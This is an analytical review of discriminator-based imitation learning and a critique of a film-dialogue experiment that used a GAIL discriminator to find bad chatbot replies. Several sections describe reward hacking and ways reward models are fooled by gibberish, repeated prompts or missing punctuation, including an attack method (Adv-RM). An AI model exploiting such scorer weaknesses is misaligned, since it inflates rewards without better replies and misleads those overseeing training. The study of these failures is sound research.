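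In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran GAD on smaller students with a different judge. GAD beat cloning on LMSYS for three of the four students they trained on GPT-5-Chat replies. The exception was the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 42.6 with GAD and 43.0 with cloning.

Chi and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and found that the balance between student and discriminator is delicate. Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Without the discriminator's warm-up, it fell to 49.0, slightly below cloning alone. Replacing the pairwise loss with the ordinary classification loss used in GAIL lowered the 3-billion student's score from 48.9 to 47.9. That student also did worse with a 7-billion discriminator (47.8) than with one its own size.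 The discriminator also needed continual retraining, because a student trained against a frozen one soon learned to exploit it.

Chi and colleagues also ran a toy test to see which of the teacher's patterns the student learns. The teacher draws a digit from 0 to 9 using a distribution with several peaks, but the student can represent only one peak. Cloning spread the student's probability over all the digits, including ones the teacher rarely produces. GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could represent and left out the others.

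This often helps imitation, since a small model does better to copy some of the teacher's behaviors well than to blend them all together. It is less helpful in a search for harmful replies. If the teacher has an unusual and harmful behavior, the student may drop it, and then no amount of sampling from the student will reveal it. The discriminator might still detect it, because the teacher's examples remain in its training data and the student no longer produces anything similar, so the ideal score under the log-ratio formula is very high. But someone would have to supply such a reply for the discriminator to score.

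### Remembering old failures

The same thing happens to the student's own failures. Suppose it sometimes invents facts and, after an update, switches to unhelpful refusals. The discriminator now trains against refusals only, so its scores for invented facts may drift over time, even though the student could easily start inventing facts again.

This is why Ma and colleagues mix old replies into the discriminator's training, a method they call persistent negatives. They keep the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's reply and a student's reply, and fill half of every discriminator batch from this pool. The old replies train only the discriminator. The student still learns from scores on its newest replies, and the total amount of discriminator training stays the same.

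The average gain was 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, which trains its discriminator on current replies alone. Keeping the old replies scored better in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four test sets, although Ma and colleagues warn that these are not independent tests. They also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's reply above the student's newest one. Over 748 updates, this accuracy fell below one half six times with GAD and once with persistent negatives. During such a dip, the reward favours the wrong reply more often than not. The dip counts are weaker evidence than the scores because they come from a single run and the student was changing at the same time.

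The pool covers only about the last 16 updates, so a failure that the student stopped producing 50 updates ago is no longer in it. This window may be long enough to steady the training, but an inspector would want a much longer archive.

### Doing without the discriminator

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) takes the use of old replies further. It samples the untrained student only once and pairs each of the student's replies with the teacher's. After a short warm-up by cloning, the student trains on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one and needs no separate reward model.

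SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning GAD, so small differences may not mean much. The differences in training time and memory are much clearer. SODA trained a 7-billion-parameter student in about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD, and used 27% less memory per processor.

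A student's own early replies seem to work better as examples of what to avoid than its later replies or those of another model. When Chen and colleagues resampled the student's replies after 100 steps, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5, and resampling after 200 steps gave 47.8. They attribute the drop to the later replies being too close to the teacher's to serve as clear negative examples. Using replies from a different model gave 48.0.

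If SODA's results hold up, many developers who only want a good imitator will have no reason to train a discriminator. They can still compute a kind of score for each reply, because direct preference optimisation implicitly defines a reward, which is the log ratio of the reply's probability after training to its probability after the warm-up. Chen and colleagues use this reward to explain why the method works, but do not test it as a way of inspecting replies.

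### Training a discriminator for inspection

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke suggested in 2018 that a learned reward model might be useful for judging replies from other systems. Most later work uses the discriminator only to train the imitator, and some choices that help the imitator would make the discriminator worse at finding harmful replies.

Training seems unlikely to reach equilibrium, where every reply gets the same score, for models of this size. In Ma and colleagues' run, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's reply about 90% of the time on average. But that figure measures how well it separates teacher from student, and an inspector needs to know how it ranks replies from a single model. Cui and colleagues found that a discriminator can separate teacher from student and still sometimes barely distinguish between one model's replies. In about 8.5% of GAD's groups of eight replies,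 the scores were nearly identical, with a spread below 15% of the overall spread.

The pairwise loss encourages this. Suppose the teacher's reply scores 2 and two student replies both score 0. The average loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. If the student replies score 1 and −1 instead, the average loss rises to 0.18, although their mean score is unchanged. Separating the student replies from each other therefore doesn't lower the loss unless it also helps to separate the student from the teacher. To counter this, Cui and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each group's scores towards the spacing of a bell curve, and a second change that widens the gaps before the student's update. Together, these changes raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 48.4 to 50.2. The penalty is a risk for anyone using the scores to find harmful replies, because it pushes scores apart even when the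 eight replies are equally good, so a reply could stand out for no reason.

Rankings also vary with the training method. Ma and colleagues gave the same 1,024 replies to two finished discriminators, one from GAD and one trained with persistent negatives. Within each group of eight replies, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.80. That is substantial agreement, but a reply near the top of one ranking could still be in the middle of the other. An easy precaution would be to train several discriminators and first read the replies that all of them rank highly.

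*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a discriminator designed for use after training. The paper argues that plain labels for expert and imitator mostly teach the discriminator style. Its method therefore relabels the model's correct reasoning as expert reasoning and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors as negatives, so that the discriminator cannot rely on style alone. Using the trained discriminator to choose among 16 candidate solutions improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points, and the discriminator located the faulty step with up to 86.1% accuracy. Scoring every token gives the most detail about where a reply goes wrong, but a single score at the end was the best training signal in seven of nine cases. Someone inspecting a model for harmful replies may reasonably accept a worse imitator in exchange for scores that show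 which words caused the problem.

The discriminator's input also matters. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained one on short descriptions of stories because one that read the full text relied heavily on length. In a separate test on repairing faulty programs, a model rewarded only by the discriminator learned to make small, human-looking edits but did not fix more bugs. The discriminator had learned to recognize what human repairs look like, but not whether they work. Bou and colleagues got much better results from discriminator rewards on tasks with checkable answers, so this failure is not inevitable, but an inspector still has to test for the property of interest.

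Li, Monroe and colleagues had already devised tests of this kind in 2017, for a separate classifier used to evaluate dialogue models. They trained and tested it on comparisons where the right result was known in advance. It should do no better than chance when both sides are human dialogue, and it should be right every time when human dialogue is compared with random utterances or with replies taken from one turn too late in the conversation. Across four such tests, the error rate of the classifier they chose was off by 19 percentage points on average. It also mistook replies drawn at random from a supervised model for human ones 37% of the time, against about 10% for their best adversarial model, even though some of the random draws were incoherent or ungrammatical.

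## The film-dialogue experiment

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar ran no checks of this kind on their discriminator. Instead, they probed it by ranking the imitator's own replies by reward and by scoring random strings of words.

### The film lines

The exchanges come from the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, a collection of conversations from the scripts of 617 films. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset, *cornell_movie_dialog*, lists 304,713 lines in 83,097 conversations, an average of fewer than four lines per conversation.

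Kasmanoff and Zalkikar used a small part of the corpus. They limited each line to five tokens, counting each punctuation mark as a token, and removed prompts with words outside their vocabulary. They replaced times and the names of people, places and languages with placeholders. The first stage of training used a little over 8,000 prompt-reply pairs, about 4% of the exchanges in the corpus.

Each of the 1,929 tokens in the vocabulary occurs at least five times. The full stop occurs 41,324 times and the question mark 27,176 times, while "you", the most common word, occurs 9,447 times. Each token has a vector of 300 numbers that represents how people use it. Most of these vectors started from a set trained on Google News text, and Kasmanoff and Zalkikar adjusted them on the film lines. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of the placeholder for a person's name included "morning", "hello", "monsieur"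 and "madame", which come next to a name or replace it in a greeting.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The twelve common tokens that Kasmanoff and Zalkikar list add up to about 134,500 occurrences, but 8,000 pairs of five-token lines contain only about 80,000 tokens. They also say that the second stage of training drew 12,000 prompts without replacement, which is impossible with 8,000 pairs. Perhaps they had a larger set of short lines and used only part of it in the first stage, but they do not say so.

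### The two networks

The imitator has an encoder for the prompt and a decoder that generates the reply, each with two recurrent layers. The encoder has 128 hidden units and processes the prompt in both directions. An attention mechanism lets the decoder refer back to individual words of the prompt. The discriminator has two encoders, one for the prompt and one for the reply, and combines their outputs into a single probability.

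Kasmanoff and Zalkikar first trained the imitator by behavioural cloning for 30 passes over the pairs. They then ran the adversarial stage over the 12,000 prompts on one graphics processor. They do not give a batch size, so we cannot tell how many updates either network received.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar write that both networks improved steadily and that the discriminator effectively told film lines from imitations. They also found it encouraging that film lines and the imitator's replies received similar rewards. But a discriminator that separates the two groups well is unlikely to reward them similarly. For example, one that outputs 0.9 for every imitation and 0.1 for every film line gives imitations a reward of 0.11 and film lines a reward of 2.30. The finished discriminator therefore probably separated the groups only weakly. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar plot its accuracy but do not discuss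 a specific value.

It is also unclear whether the adversarial stage improved the replies. The paper compares the imitator's replies before and after that stage on three prompts. When someone asks "how's everything?", the character in the film answers "everything is everything." The cloned imitator answered "it's everything treat them". After adversarial training, it answered "it's everything family." on one draw and "it's everything treat." on another, and the discriminator gave the second a higher reward. Another prompt greets a doctor with something like "good evening". The cloned imitator returned the greeting almost exactly as the film does, with extra exclamation marks, whereas the adversarially trained one produced "you captain." and "day!", and the discriminator gave "you captain." the higher reward. These examples give no reason to think the imitator improved, though three prompts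 are too few to show that it got worse.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar do not mention setting any exchanges aside for testing. After 30 passes over such short lines, the imitator may have memorised some of them. One of its high-scoring replies contains "said speak" followed by a placeholder for a nationality, and a film reply in the same table contains "you said speak" followed by the same kind of placeholder. A discriminator trained on the film line would almost certainly give a near-copy a high score.

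### Ranking the imitator's replies

For the first probe, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar looked at the replies with the highest and lowest rewards. They show four prompts from the top of the ranking and three from the bottom.

The top-ranked replies include "ok what? she good?", an apparently nonsensical answer to "i was just wondering". Counting the question marks, it has six tokens, one more than the experiment allowed, so it is more likely two separate replies, "ok what?" and "she good?". The first would be a reasonable answer, close in meaning to the film's "wondering what?". If this reading is right, the most striking example of a high-scoring incoherent reply is not actually incoherent.

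The imitator's bottom two replies are both "? ? ?". One responds to "turn around!", where the film has "what?", and the other to "she bought it", where the film has "why?". The third reply, to "can you see anything?", is "wo, -", where the film has "what is it?".

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar noticed that the best and worst cases most often arose because the film reply was a follow-up question. The imitator tried to produce a question too, and got a high reward for a word with a question mark but a low one for question marks alone. They conclude that the discriminator had learned to reward replies containing both words and punctuation.

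That seems a fair reading of the examples, though they do not report how many replies they ranked or how many followed the pattern. The ranking is also more sensible than one might expect from a study of the discriminator's failures, since the replies with the least content came last, as they should. An incoherent reply that fooled the discriminator would be near the top, and the clearest candidate there may be an artifact of the table's cells running together.

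### Scoring random strings

In the second probe, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar scored strings of five random tokens and compared their rewards with those of film lines and the imitator's replies. Most of the random strings scored low, but a few, which they call adversarial, scored high. The legend of their reward histogram includes the highest-scoring random string in the sample.

*Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an input that someone designs to confuse a model into a wrong prediction. The random strings confused the discriminator, but nobody designed them, so they don't strictly fit this definition.

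Kasmanoff and Zalkikar do not report how many strings they drew, how many scored high, or what reward counted as high. They also do not report which prompts went with the strings, although the discriminator scores a reply together with its prompt.

We also need to know how the tokens were drawn to interpret the report of "a few" high-scoring random strings. If every token in the vocabulary was equally likely, only about one string in 386 would contain a question mark. If tokens were drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the film lines, the share could be as high as two thirds. The same discriminator, if it favours question marks, would then give high scores to many more strings under the second scheme.

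The same caution applies to much larger models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificially generated prompts make a language model write far too much or repeat itself. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, which they defined explicitly. They warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

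### What a sample can cover

The table shows how long it would take to score every possible reply to one prompt at a million replies per second. The longest replies it covers have five tokens, and there are 1,929⁵ of them.

| Tokens in the reply | Possible strings | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,929 | 0.002 seconds |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 7.2 billion | 2 hours |
| 4 | 13.8 trillion | 160 days |
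| 5 | 26.7 quadrillion | about 850 years |

Nobody can list all the high-scoring five-token strings this way, but a random sample can estimate how common they are. The estimate's precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of strings, just as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

Suppose one string in 1,000 scores above some threshold. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, with a standard error of 10, so we would know the rate to within about 20%. But at that rate there would be roughly 27 trillion high-scoring strings, and we would have seen only 100. If the sample contained none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 (at the usual 95% confidence level), or about 800 billion strings.

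Sampling also becomes inefficient when the strings are very rare. The expected number of hits is the sample size times the probability, so a string type with a probability of one in a billion would probably not turn up in a sample of a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives this as the reason plain random sampling fails for low-probability events. It instead draws more often from the inputs likely to produce them, then corrects for the oversampling.

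Eshra and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling in stages. They score a random sample, keep the highest-scoring part, and make small random changes to those cases. A changed case replaces the old one only if its score stays above the current cut-off. Then they raise the cut-off and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, and 30% of the cases after three stages exceed the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The team needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of severe behaviour. Someone could apply the same method to the film discriminator by changing one token of a high-scoring string at a time.

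Sampling is unnecessary for short replies, because every possible reply can be scored. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which replies people prefer. They asked what the greatest thing ever is, in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, up to about 256,000 tokens. The number of combinations grows too quickly to search longer sequences exhaustively, so they used an optimisation method for those.

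The film vocabulary is much smaller, so at the speed assumed above, one could score every reply of one or two tokens to hundreds of prompts in under an hour. This would include some realistic replies, since film lines such as "what?" and "why?" are only two tokens long. It would also produce a complete ranking of these short replies, including every two-token reply that the discriminator overrates.

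### The claim about harmful replies

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar conclude that they are the first to show how to use GAIL to characterise dialogue models' tendency towards "producing adverse and harmful replies". Their results do not support the claim about harm, because they did not measure toxicity and none of the replies in their tables is toxic.

They could have done so with existing tools. Three years earlier, Henderson and colleagues had run an automatic detector over the same film corpus. It classed 2,020 lines (0.66%) as hate speech and 6,953 (2.28%) as offensive. At those rates, the 16,000 or so lines in the first training stage would include about 100 of hate speech and 365 of offensive language. Short lines may differ from long ones, and the vocabulary filter may have removed some of the worst words, but the training data probably still included some offensive lines, all labelled as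 expert replies. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar also do not report what rewards the discriminator gave these lines.

The claim about adverse replies has a little more support, because some random strings did score highly. But one training run is not enough to tell whether those scores reflect something about film dialogue or only one set of weights. A discriminator trained from different random starting weights might give all of those strings low scores.

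The experiment also has no baseline, so we can't tell whether the reward helps find bad replies any better than an easier method, such as reading the same number of replies at random. If half of all the imitator's replies are incoherent, a method that finds incoherent replies half the time is no better than random reading. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar did not test another dialogue system either, so the experiment provides no evidence that a string that fools this discriminator has any connection with what other systems produce.

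The abstract is more careful than the conclusion. It says that the discriminator's results indicate the limitations of dialogue models, and argues that the technique can be used to identify adverse behaviour. That is a reasonable proposal to base on a small student project, but the experiment did not test it.

### The smallest useful rerun

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repetition or extension of the experiment. The closest later work is probably *DIAL* (2025), which trains simulated users to expose failures in dialogue systems. A discriminator rewards the simulated users for realistic messages. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the method samples eight alternatives and trains the simulator to prefer the higher-scoring ones. *DIAL* avoids optimising the discriminator's reward directly because that reward depends on the current simulator and is easy to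 exploit. It uses high scores to find messages worth imitating, whereas Kasmanoff and Zalkikar wanted to find messages whose high scores were unwarranted.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar have put their code online, and both networks are small, so a rerun should not take much computing. It could set aside whole films that neither network trains on, then train both networks five times from different random starting weights. In each run, a random string would count as high-scoring if its reward exceeded the median reward for replies from the films set aside. Fixing this rule in advance would prevent anyone from choosing a threshold after seeing which strings looked interesting.

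The next step would be to score 100,000 strings with all tokens equally likely, and another 100,000 with tokens drawn at their frequency in the film lines. This would supply the missing rate and show how much it depends on how the tokens are sampled. The other four discriminators could then score the high-scoring strings from each run. Strings that score highly on all five would be much better evidence of a general weakness than strings that score highly on only one.

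The first baseline could be a simple rule that gives a high score to any reply with at least one word and a question mark. If the rule and the discriminator give high scores to mostly the same random strings, there is little reason to look for a further explanation of the discriminator's choices.

Testing for harm requires replies from the imitator. If it wrote 10,000 replies and used offensive language as often as the film corpus does, a detector would class about 228 of them as offensive. If the reward were unrelated to offensiveness, the 1,000 replies with the highest rewards would include about 23 of these, give or take 5. Twice as many would be clear evidence that high rewards help to find offensive replies. A count well below 23 would mean that the highest-reward replies are a poor place to start looking for them.

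The method of generating replies could change these numbers greatly. Henderson and colleagues trained two dialogue models on Twitter conversations in which their detector classified 3.63% of messages as offensive. For one of the models, HRED, the rate was only 0.21% when they searched for its most probable replies, but 4.06% when they sampled words at random according to its probabilities. A rerun that recorded only the most probable replies could therefore make an imitator look far safer than it is.

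Modern chatbots show the same effect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it always took its most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them.

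That many draws would be practical with the film imitator but would take a lot of computation with a large model. Angell and colleagues therefore drew responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. A rerun would need something like this only if offensive replies were much rarer than they are in the films.

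People would still have to read some of the replies. Henderson and colleagues found that their detector had classed "killing" a process, an ordinary phrase in computer support, as hate speech. Toxicity detectors also don't detect incoherence. Two readers could judge 200 high-scoring replies and 200 random ones in mixed order, without seeing the rewards. Seeing the prompts would let them distinguish a terse but sensible answer like "ok what?" from nonsense.

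Finally, the experiment needs a second dialogue model, preferably one whose probabilities are available. The researchers could then calculate how likely that model is to give each flagged reply to the same prompt, and compare this with the probabilities of ordinary replies of the same length. Without this comparison, even a carefully repeated experiment would cover only one small imitator and the discriminator trained against it.

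## Why nonsense can score highly

A discriminator can give nonsense a high score because it relies on a shortcut, a surface feature such as length or punctuation that happens to separate the two sets of replies it was trained on. The nonsense may also be unlike anything in the training data, where theory leaves the score undefined. Or a model may have been trained against the discriminator long enough to learn to produce nonsense that it wrongly scores highly. Only the first two causes can explain the high-scoring random strings in the film experiment, because no model was trained to produce them.

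### Shortcuts

Google's Smart Reply suggested short answers to emails. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) kept a Smart Reply model fixed and trained a discriminator to tell its replies from human ones. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To see what the discriminator had learned, the researchers ranked 100 generated replies to each of 100 emails by score. Longer replies scored much higher, even when they were incoherent. Among replies of the same length, the scores had almost no relation to the generator's probabilities (an average rank correlation of −0.02), and less common wording tended to score well. For an email asking whether the recipient was going to a party, the top-scoring one-word replies were "Ya", "Maybe" and "Yeah", whereas the generator's most probable ones were "Yes", "No" and "yes". "Thank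 you", which the generator gave a high probability, was consistently missing from the discriminator's top replies.

These scores are reasonable estimates of who wrote a reply. Models of this type write too many short replies, so a long reply is more likely to be human. Suppose 62.5% of human replies and 37.5% of generated ones were longer than some cut-off (the real figures are unknown). A rule based only on length would then be as accurate as the discriminator, and it would give an incoherent long reply the same score as a good one. Training would correct this only if incoherent long replies appeared often enough among the generated examples. The film discriminator's high scores for words followed by a question mark could have a similar cause.

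Kannan and Vinyals note that rarer language isn't necessarily better, and that they have no evidence that a model which fools the discriminator would also do better with human judges.

Training on human ratings does not remove the problem. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) introduced ADEM, a network trained on crowdworkers' ratings to score a reply from 1 to 5, given the conversation so far and a reference reply by a person. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested it on Twitter conversations that people had rated 4 or higher on average, then altered the replies.

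| Reply | Average ADEM score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
| Same words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Same words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Repeating the conversation back as the reply scored 3.03, also above the human replies. Sai and colleagues then searched about 470,000 tweets for the one that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. ADEM gave these an average of 3.93, but human annotators gave a sample of 250 top-scoring replies an average of 1.9. In one conversation where somebody mentioned getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply expressing hope that the cold would clear up soon and 3.9 to an offer of something autographed.

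ADEM's design is partly at fault. For a given conversation and reference reply, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the new reply, so moving those numbers in a certain direction always raises the score. The scores also barely vary, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the original replies, so a small quirk can put a reply at the top of the ranking. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* had already reported that ADEM's scores stay close to the average, and attributed this to a training loss that heavily penalises wrong extreme predictions.

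ADEM is a recurrent network from 2017, and a scorer built on a current language model would probably detect a reversed sentence. But ADEM is a fair comparison for the film discriminator, which is also a small recurrent network.

A discriminator can come to rely more on shortcuts as the imitator improves. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed this with simulated robot arms in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Early in training, the discriminator can tell the robot from the human operator by whether it performs the task. Once the robot performs the task well, that difference shrinks, and the discriminator has to rely more on differences that are irrelevant to the task.

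In one task, the robot had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy on the 100 human demonstrations by memorising where the blocks lay at the start. It then classified 25 new human demonstrations as the robot's attempts. When Żołna and colleagues started the robot's attempts from the same block positions as the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the robot from a human, and the robot learned much better.

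To fix this, they penalised the discriminator for telling the two sides apart in the opening frames, when neither had done anything relevant yet. With that change, the best reward in the first 12 hours of training rose from about 30 to about 180, out of a possible 200.

The comparison with dialogue is imperfect because a robot can't choose where the blocks lie, whereas a dialogue model chooses every word of its reply. The model could add question marks until they no longer distinguish it from people. Memorisation is a risk for text too, as a discriminator may recognise the film lines it trained on. A rough equivalent of the opening frames would be film lines and imitations with the words in each one shuffled. If the discriminator can still separate the two groups, it relies at least partly on vocabulary, punctuation or length.

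### Inputs unlike the training data

The best evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from reward models. They learn from human preferences rather than from labels for who wrote each reply, so the results apply to discriminators only by analogy.

Christian and colleagues used ten similar reward models to score every one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and found large differences between the models. Of two models from the same developer, one gave its top scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. The other gave its top scores to words such as "freedom", "life" and "opportunity", and its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code.

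They also had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia. On average, two models put a random pair of items in the same order just over three-quarters of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Some of this variation must come from different training data. The underlying language model also had an effect, which suggests that reward models inherit quirks from the models they start from.

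The models appear to have inherited a bias towards common words. More frequent words scored higher in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, in eight when it asked for the greatest and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of the bias. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word was, the bias remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but appeared in eight for "worst".

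A discriminator that starts as a copy of a language model, as in generative adversarial distillation (GAD), might inherit the same bias, though training could cancel it. If the imitator overuses common phrases, the discriminator learns to score them lower, as happened with "Thank you" in the email experiment.

Many of the highest-scoring longer answers that Christian and colleagues found were ungrammatical. One winning answer to "What is the best thing ever?" ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!". Strings of code fragments, though, were among the lowest-scoring results.

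So unfamiliar text does not score highly by default. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave random sequences of 2,048 tokens to a reward model at the top of a public ranking. The sequences scored −3.42 on average, compared with 17.48 for answers by GPT-5, and none of the 800 beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. On a second reward model, 1% of the sequences beat the GPT-5 answer. The film experiment showed the same general pattern.

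Scores can also become unreliable on ordinary text from a new source. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* trained a version of ADEM without replies from one of its dialogue models. The scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings on the full test set, but only 0.03 on replies from the excluded model. One model's replies may vary less in quality than the full set, which would lower the correlation anyway. Still, a discriminator will probably have a similar problem with replies from a newer chatbot.

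Random sampling will miss most of a scorer's weak points. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for them with Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write replies that the target reward model scores above the average for ordinary replies but a second reward model scores very low. An attack succeeded if the target scored the reply above an ordinary one but a judge rated it worse.

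| Target reward model | What it overrated | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Replies that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Random text in the middle of a long reply | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Replies without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

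The paper summarises these results as success rates of over 80%. The human figures come from only 50 samples per method, and the 24% shows how much the result can depend on the judge. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same replies may fool the language models used as judges, which is plausible but hard to prove from these numbers alone.

The weaknesses were largely specific to each model. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and attacks involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly. The film discriminator rewarded punctuation, which seems to be almost the opposite of the largest Nemotron model's weakness.

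Imitation discriminators may be less likely than reward models to score nonsense highly. A reward model is trained on people's choices between replies that are mostly both fluent, so it gets few examples of random text. A discriminator is trained on whatever the imitator writes, which includes plenty of garbled text when the imitator is weak. This might be why "? ? ?" scored so low in the film experiment. The advantage would shrink as the imitator improved and stopped producing garbled text.

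### Training against a fixed scorer

A scorer that works well on ordinary replies can fail once a model is trained to score highly on it. The model may learn to raise its score without improving its replies, which is known as reward hacking.

Chi and colleagues tested this in their work on GAD. They trained a student by cloning, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its replies for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for further training of the student. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. A student whose discriminator kept training did not collapse in this way over thousands of steps.

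The frozen discriminator was trained only on replies from the teacher and from a student that already imitated it fairly well. Those replies probably included few rambling, 1,300-token ones, so training did little to lower the scores of such replies. If the discriminator keeps training, these replies are added to its examples of the student's writing as soon as they appear, and their scores fall.

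Very long replies are not necessarily nonsense, but other experiments have failed completely. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model. Within a few hundred updates, the generator's output moved outside the range the reward model had learned to judge, into a region where everything scored highly, and the videos collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues produced the clearest case in text. They trained language models to produce gibberish, and the only feedback was the score from the same reward model that had rejected every random sequence. Two versions of the attack reached average scores of 33.64 and 43.78, against 17.48 for GPT-5's answers. In the first version, 97.6% of the gibberish replies scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and in the second all of them did.

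Updating the scorer helps but does not guarantee reliable scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a scorer and a model trained together can settle into shared errors, and recommends tying the scorer to outside human preferences. Even with GAD, Chi and colleagues chose among saved versions of the student partly by whether its replies were an acceptable length, so they evidently thought length needed monitoring.

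According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, updating the discriminator only once per imitator update can also leave it undertrained, with noisy scores that are easy to exploit. The paper's remedies are to update the discriminator more often, keep old examples in its training data, and cap extreme rewards. A cap is awkward for someone inspecting the discriminator, because all the replies above it get the same top score.

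Small scoring errors can have a large effect when training compares replies within a group. Suppose that four of eight replies contain a question mark and score 0.71, while the other four score 0.70. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into 1 and −1, the same values that scores of 10 and 0 would produce. A shortcut that adds 0.01 to the score can therefore determine the whole update for that prompt. Cui and colleagues prove that this normalization amplifies noise in the scores when a group's scores are close together.

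### What a high-scoring string is evidence of

All of these failures come from the discriminator's training data, the model it started from and how it extrapolates, and randomly generated strings can reveal them. A high-scoring nonsense string is therefore primarily evidence about the discriminator.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar could reply that the discriminator's score is also the imitator's reward, so a dialogue model trained on that score could learn to produce the string. The experiments with fixed scorers show that this can happen. How likely it is depends on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, whether the model can find such strings, and whether the scorer keeps learning.

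Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, the best possible final model gives each reply a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose a nonsense string starts out a trillion times less likely than an ordinary reply, but its reward is higher by 2. With β = 1, training multiplies its relative probability by e², or about 7, which makes no practical difference. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the string is still about 2,000 times less likely. With β = 0.05, the factor is e⁴⁰, and the string becomes over 200,000 times more likely than the ordinary reply.

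Ma and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001 in their version of GAD, and Zhang and colleagues used no penalty. Neither setting would do much to rule out nonsense that kept a high score.

However, the formula describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach. Policy-gradient training needs some partly successful replies to start from, which Zhang and colleagues had. In the more successful version of their attack, about 1% of the gibberish replies beat GPT-5's answers before any training.

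Ordinary training seems to produce such replies much less often than a deliberate search does. Bukharin and colleagues also trained models against the same three reward models without searching for attacks, continuing for three times the training length that gave the best results. Human judges counted 18% to 24% of these models' replies as successful attacks, compared with 79% to 100% for Adv-RM. Many of the overtrained models' replies were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. A developer who trains for too long against a fixed scorer would therefore probably see odd but readable replies before gibberish.

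The defence is weak for the film experiment because the discriminator kept training. If the imitator had started to produce one of the high-scoring random strings, the discriminator would have received it as an example of the imitator's writing and would probably have lowered the string's score. Someone could test the defence by freezing the finished discriminator, continuing to train the imitator against it, and checking whether similar strings appear. Without that test, we know only that the strings would have earned a high reward if the imitator had produced them.

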